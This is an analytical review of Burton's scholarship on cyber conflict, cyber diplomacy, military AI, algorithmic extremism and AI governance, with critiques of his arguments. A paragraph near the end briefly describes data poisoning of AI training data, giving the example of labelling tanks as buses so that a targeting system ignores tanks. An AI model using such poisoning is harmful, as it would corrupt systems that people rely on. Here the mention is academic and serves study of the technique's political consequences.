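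Burton and Christou consider four ways out of cyber conflict, which they take from the political scientist Lene Hansen. Stabilisation means that rivals stay rivals but restrain themselves, as in the détente of the 1970s. Replacement means that another fear takes the place of the current one. Silencing removes the issue from security debates, at some risk to free speech. Burton and Christou prefer the fourth, rearticulation, which means offering a political solution to the grievances behind the conflict, though they expect states that benefit from cyber operations to resist it.

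Burton and Christou's goal is "positive" peace, an idea from the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung. Negative peace is the absence of direct violence, while positive peace also requires the absence of structural violence, the harm that unjust institutions do. If nobody attacked a country's networks but its government read every citizen's messages, the country would have only negative peace. Burton and Christou therefore want policy to start from the individual's rights and to work on each layer of the internet. States could agree not to tap undersea cables, engineers could write safer protocols, and legislators could give people control of their personal data, as the EU has done.

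They suggest a "polycentric" system of governance, in which companies, regional bodies, civil society and governments would all make rules at different levels. They acknowledge the main objection, which is that such systems work best in communities whose members know one another and can enforce shared norms, while much of the internet is anonymous. They conclude that top-down rules made by states are useful but not enough, which leaves a much smaller role for a treaty of the kind Burton proposed in 2017. Anonymity is also a problem for mediation, which they suggest too, because a mediator needs to know who the two sides are.

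Burton and Christou blame talk of cyberwar, along with the spread of cyber weapons, for destabilising practices among the leading cyber powers. A realist would say that states hack because it works and because their rivals do it, and would continue whatever it was called. The article has good examples of alarming language and of harmful operations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the language on the operations, so the language may merely accompany them. CYBERCULT's comparison of culture with material motives could have helped here.

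Burton and Christou anticipate the question of why peace should be possible online when it is so hard to achieve elsewhere, and answer that states have managed to regulate the sea, space and nuclear weapons. But states did much of that through treaties, an approach the two consider insufficient, and nuclear inspectors could count physical objects.

Peace Science Digest's *Building Peace in Cyberspace* summarised the article for readers interested in preventing war. The wider argument about the term has continued. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026) takes a middle position, examining when the idea of war clarifies what states do online and when it distorts it. That seems a better question than whether to drop the word. "War" is a good description of Russia's attacks on Ukraine, which have come from both its hackers and its army, but a poor description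 of data theft.

### Cyber diplomacy and malicious cultures

Burton coordinates CYDIPLO, a cyber diplomacy network that brings together people who study how states negotiate. Besides Waikato and Brussels, its members are the universities of Warwick, Leiden and Bologna, Tallinn University of Technology and International Christian University in Tokyo. Leiden hosted the online launch. According to the University of Waikato (2021), the launch was to cover law, psychology, technology and gender, and the network planned further events in Tokyo and Washington. Burton told the university that the questions included "What is okay and not okay on the Internet?"

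A 2025 special forum on the EU in *The Hague Journal of Diplomacy* very likely grew out of the CYDIPLO network. Burton wrote its five-page introduction, *The European Union's Approaches to Cyber Diplomacy*, with Joachim Koops, Wilhelm Vosse and Christou. The journal record does not mention CYDIPLO, so the inference rests on his co-authors' affiliations: Koops works at Leiden, Vosse at International Christian University and Christou at Warwick.

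His current project at Lancaster, CYBER MALCULT, runs until February 2027. Besides Soare, his co-investigators are the computer scientist Neeraj Suri, the maritime security researcher Basil Germond, and J. Whyte. Lancaster's entry gives the project's full title, "Countering Malicious Online Security Cultures", but doesn't describe its aims further. The title suggests that Burton has moved from studying the cultures of governments to studying those of the people who attack them. He and Lain had already touched on this in 2020, when they wrote that Chinese nationalist hackers form communities with their own cultures and hierarchies, and that Beijing both uses and fears these hackers.

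## How did he come to write about AI, and what does he argue?

Burton came to AI through cyber conflict. In June 2018, a few months after his stay at NATO's cyber centre in Tallinn, the centre called for papers for its next annual conference. He contributed one with Simona Soare, who works on transatlantic defence. The organisers received 111 abstracts and published 29 papers, according to the centre's *11th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2019), and at least two reviewers read each paper without knowing who wrote it.

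In *Understanding the strategic implications of the weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*, Burton and Soare (2019) complain that earlier writers mostly discussed the technical, ethical and legal limits of military AI, and they ask how it would affect strategy. They sort military AI into types, examine its uses in cyberspace, and then consider how AI built into land, sea, air and space forces might affect combined arms operations, in which different kinds of forces fight together. The two main effects they expect are that armed forces will decide and act faster and that commanders will know more about what is happening around them.

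These effects can work against each other. Software on a warship might identify an approaching aircraft sooner than the crew could, which helps the captain. But if everyone's weapons react faster, the captain has less time to check whether the software has mistaken an airliner for a bomber.

Much of this was still a forecast in 2019. By 2025 armed forces had AI in drones, uncrewed boats and submarines, and in systems that help choose targets in real time, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). The same paper criticises existing rules for grouping weapons that use modern AI with older autonomous weapons, so the kind of sorting that Burton and Soare attempted is still needed. Any such list now also has to include general-purpose language models, which armed forces can adapt to their own uses, according to the Belfer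 Center, a research centre at Harvard.

### A city under attack

Soare and Burton next imagined an attack on a whole city. Their chapter in Ertan, Floyd and colleagues' *Cyber Threats and NATO 2030* (2020) opens in February 2030 in Megalopolinn, a fictional city of more than ten million people and the capital of a NATO country. Hackers linked to an authoritarian state turn the city's own connected devices against its 5G network, while a self-learning worm spreads from one public service to the next. Half the population loses power and water. The automated canals flood an area about the size of Brussels, and a video circulates in which the mayor seems to mock desperate residents. The mayor then goes on television and blames a hostile neighbour without consulting the national government. Three days after the attack begins, rioters threaten to break into City Hall.

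In the chapter, Soare and Burton argue that local governments are easier targets than national ones because they run outdated software, struggle to pay for skilled staff, and rarely have a say in national decisions about the satellites and phone networks they rely on. They also criticise other writers on smart cities for treating security as a technical problem, when most attacks involve deceiving somebody. They want local officials to take part in national planning, but say they are not asking for the armed forces to help govern cities.

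The Megalopolinn scenario, in which nearly everything fails at once, is hard to reconcile with "Desecuritising cybersecurity". In that paper, published the same year, Burton and Clare Lain asked governments to respond to the real impact of cyberattacks instead of the expected one. Soare and Burton say they want to raise awareness of overlooked risks and are not predicting the future, but the officials who warned of mass cyberterrorism after 2001 could have said the same. The two works agree more closely on remedies, which are largely civilian in both.

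### Machines, the state and war

Burton's largest project on technology is *Emerging Technologies and International Security* (Steff, Burton and Soare, 2021), a book he edited with Soare and Reuben Steff, a colleague at Waikato. It covers AI and drones, but also deepfakes, 3D-printed guns and water points for poor communities. Its three-level structure comes from Kenneth Waltz, an American realist who looked for the causes of war in human nature, the internal make-up of states and the international system. The book's own levels are the international system, the state, and the relationship between the state and society.

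In the chapters on the international system, the contributors mostly ask how AI will affect the balance of power, especially between the United States and China. Steff warns that small states which expect AI to be cheap and easy to buy may end up dependent on the great powers, a danger similar to those Burton had described for New Zealand. The chapters on the state cover how different governments use the same tools. Soare argues that authoritarian rulers use them to restrict what citizens can read, while democracies restrict information less and so leave more room for disinformation. In the part on society, William Hoverd criticises governments for expecting the public to believe their announcements of cyber threats without evidence.

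A single technology can affect all three levels. A deepfake might deceive voters, prompt their government to regulate social media, and start a dispute with the country that made it. The editors chose the three levels partly to show how technology was wearing away the boundaries between them.

Burton's own chapter, *Histories of technologies* (2021), which he wrote with funding from his Brussels fellowship, comes first in *Emerging Technologies and International Security*. It deals with an old dispute between technological determinists, who hold that inventions have effects of their own on society, and scholars in science and technology studies, who answer that politics and culture shape both the inventions and their uses. On the second view, mass surveillance came about because the American government turned the internet to that purpose after the attacks of 11 September 2001, not because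 of the internet alone.

He applies the debate to two events. During the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in 2010, social media helped protesters to organise and to spread pictures of police brutality. But people also had reasons to rebel, such as inequality and repression, and their governments used the same technology to crush them. Towards the end of the Cold War, Western television and an expensive race for space weapons put pressure on a Soviet system that was already weak. Burton concludes that technology is only ever likely to be one cause among many, and that its influence is hard to weigh. His examples support this conclusion better than the stronger claim in his introduction, which describes the end of the Cold War as "defined by technology".

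He is also sceptical of military "revolutions". The firebombing of Tokyo killed about 100,000 people before the United States dropped any atomic bomb, so he asks whether nuclear weapons were revolutionary because of their destructive power or because of how they changed people's behaviour. He treats AI as another gradual development. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, with "AI winters" in between, when interest collapsed because computers were too weak or data too scarce. This history usefully corrects claims that AI came from nowhere, but a long build-up can still end in a sudden change, as when decades of research on the atom led to the bomb in 1945.

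The book also contains a chapter by Burton and Francis Okpaleke on drones under President George W. Bush, whose doctrine was to strike threats before they fully formed. Albasar (2023), who reviewed the book for the *Social Review of Technology and Change*, reports that Okpaleke and Burton think drones undermined American policy and drew criticism from abroad, even though drones seem well suited to such a doctrine because they can watch and attack distant targets without risking a pilot. People chose the targets in those strikes, and the American drones that made targeted killing notorious had human crews, so the criticism was about decisions that officials and officers had made. Burton blurs this in his history chapter, where he writes that drones "capable of fully autonomous use of force" have become tools for assassination.

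Albasar calls the book excellent but finds its first part too focused on the balance of power, when so many conflicts now involve proxies, guerrillas and other non-state groups. Albasar also thought much of the discussion was hypothetical because military AI was not yet fully in use, an objection that is much weaker now. Finally, Albasar criticises Soare for contrasting democratic with authoritarian AI without mentioning that Western systems also reinforce inequalities of race and gender.

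### "Algorithmic extremism?"

*Algorithmic extremism?* (2023), whose subjects include racism, is Burton's best-developed work on AI and followed his UNU-CRIS fellowship on AI and human security. In it, he examines the harm AI itself may do, whereas governments tend to think of AI as a tool against extremism, such as software that finds and deletes terrorist videos. He starts from the claim that people have presented AI as an existential threat throughout its history. He then argues that this securitisation influenced how AI was designed and used, and that AI now helps to polarise societies and contributes to political violence.

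His best-known example of the fear is *The Terminator*, in which a machine starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. Burton thinks these films did more than anything else to shape popular awareness of AI. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *AI should be better understood and managed*, he writes that distrust of machines helped make governments and security agencies want to influence the technology, partly to reduce its risks and partly to exploit it.

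Here he seems to combine two fears. A government may fear AI itself, or it may want AI because it fears a rival. American intelligence agencies took up AI during the Cold War for surveillance, nuclear defence and the automated interrogation of spies, and their enemy was the Soviet Union. In the book Burton had just edited, the Americans who press for military AI are afraid of falling behind China. Both fears are cases of securitisation, but they call for different remedies. Calmer talk about AI might help if fear of AI is driving its military use, but it would do little to reassure people who want military AI because they fear China.

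Burton's examples of the harm AI does include Russia's interference in the 2016 American election and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters. He also points to armed drones in Ukraine, which he says can now operate with full autonomy, and to the tracking of infections during the pandemic, which raised worries about privacy. He finds problems at every stage of AI, from its design and data to its use and results. For example, a video site might reward its algorithm for keeping people watching, train it on the clicks of angry viewers, and end up recommending more videos that make people angry.

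These cases illustrate the argument but do not test it. To show that an algorithm radicalises people, a researcher would have to compare people who used it with similar people who did not. The cases also differ widely. Tracking a virus may threaten privacy without polarising anyone, and nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica's targeting decided an election.

Later experiments have been less alarming than Burton's article. Liu and colleagues (2025) gave viewers slanted recommendations on a site resembling YouTube, to imitate a "filter bubble" in which people mostly see one side. The effects on their political attitudes were limited. An earlier audit of TikTok by Shin and Jitkajornwanich (2024), however, concluded that its algorithm promotes self-radicalisation. An audit records what an algorithm recommends, but showing how the videos affect viewers requires further evidence. Some of those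 viewers will have sought out extremist material because they already agreed with it.

The experiments are stronger evidence against the broad claim about polarisation than against the narrower one about violence. They covered short periods, and very few people ever commit political violence. An algorithm could have no effect on thousands of ordinary viewers and still help to push one or two towards an attack, and the average result would not show this. Burton's claim about violence could still be true, but he would need evidence about those few people, such as their viewing histories before they turned violent.

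Researchers have since moved on to newer kinds of AI. Chatbots and automatic translation already help extremists reach recruits. *When AI Agents Recruit*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, predicts that AI agents will be the next problem because they can plan and carry out campaigns with many steps. *Beyond Misuse* comes closer to Burton's view that AI is more than a tool in extremists' hands. It suggests that AI may create the conditions for violence by disrupting jobs and institutions, even if no algorithm radicalises anybody. If so, frightening talk about AI could also do harm, since people who believe a technology will destroy humanity may feel justified in attacking those who build it.

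Burton could be accused of securitising AI himself. He objects to presenting AI as a threat, yet Lancaster's account of the article describes AI's effects as a threat to national security. He could fairly reply that he is asking only for more attention to AI's human, social and psychological effects, not for exceptional measures. Even so, a minister who wanted more power to police the internet could quote the article in support.

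### Fear at Bletchley Park

Burton took the argument to a wider audience in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In an article for The Conversation, he warned that "the real threat may come from governments themselves". He argued that governments had helped shape AI and so could not oversee it impartially.

Most of his evidence is about surveillance, and this is the article's best material because the abuses have already happened. China uses facial recognition and censorship to control its population, and AI is part of its oppression of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. He also gives examples from democracies. Leaks in 2013 revealed that the American government had automated tools for sifting huge amounts of data on people's internet use, and that Britain reportedly had access to them. Police forces use algorithms to predict where crime will happen, which can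 send more officers into ethnic minority neighbourhoods.

He is less convincing on superintelligence. He says that governments could use the idea of AI as an existential threat to grab power, misuse the technology themselves or pursue narrow national interests. They could, but a threat can be politically useful and also real. Nuclear weapons could destroy cities, and they also, as Burton had said in his history chapter, helped to create a centralised and powerful "national security state". Knowing who gains from a warning is a good reason to check it carefully, but that requires evidence about what AI systems can do, and the article offers none.

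Burton calls the pace of AI development alarming, notes that developers do not understand exactly how their most advanced algorithms work, and worries about companies that rush to release products. He wanted national authorities to invest in testing, but wrote that neither the capabilities nor the authorities existed yet.

That was a little too strong even then, because a British government taskforce was already building such tests. At the summit, Sunak's government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which has since tested leading companies' models, some before release. The United States set up its own institute. Governments now test models, but testing what a model does in a given situation doesn't explain why it does it, so the "black box" problem Burton described mostly remains.

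In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the government said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. This fits Burton's worries rather well, as he had urged in "Algorithmic extremism?" that the security of AI systems should not override concern about their social effects. A government may have good reasons to give one institute a narrow job, but someone else then has to deal with those effects.

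### Old theories for a new technology

In 2024 Burton wrote a short essay for the *RUSI Journal*, published by a British defence think tank, on whether AI requires a revolution in theory. *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines* argues that scholars already have most of the theory they need. Realists can explain an AI arms race with the "security dilemma", in which one state arms to feel safer and its frightened rivals then arm as well. Liberals can study the rules and institutions that might govern AI. Marxist, feminist and postcolonial scholars can examine who supplies the data and labour, and whom biased systems harm. Burton places his own work on securitisation in this critical group, and adds that talk of existential threat helps raise money for military AI projects.

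Burton's essay is more favourable to the old theories than the 2021 book was. According to Albasar, one of the book's main arguments was that mainstream theories of international relations could not adequately explain the new technologies. The two positions are compatible if the theories are sound but need updating, which is roughly what Burton says in the essay. But he doesn't set the theories against one another, as he did in his thesis on NATO. If realism explains the arms race and liberalism explains the attempts to regulate it, readers will want to know which is likely to win, and Burton doesn't address this.

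The essay is more original in what it says about other disciplines. Burton thinks international relations scholars who study AI should spend as much time on computer science journals as on their own. His example is data poisoning, in which an attacker slips corrupted examples into the data an AI system learns from. Someone might label pictures of tanks as buses, so that a targeting system later ignores tanks. He says computer scientists have written a great deal about how to do this, but hardly anyone has studied its political causes and consequences. A political scientist could ask which states would try it, how a victim would prove who was responsible, and whether officers would still trust a system after an attack.

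He also recommends linguistics for understanding language models, economics for explaining why companies release products too early, and psychology for studying how AI affects the thinking of the people who use it in war. His other reason for including psychology, that AI systems are "neural networks", is weak because artificial neural networks resemble brains only loosely.

Burton warns that without more of this cooperation, his discipline will stagnate and have less and less to offer policymakers. He has begun to follow his own advice, as his CYBER MALCULT team includes a computer scientist. His later use of quantum physics in "Quantum Alliance?" is riskier because it borrows another field's vocabulary, whereas his proposed work on data poisoning would draw on another field's findings.
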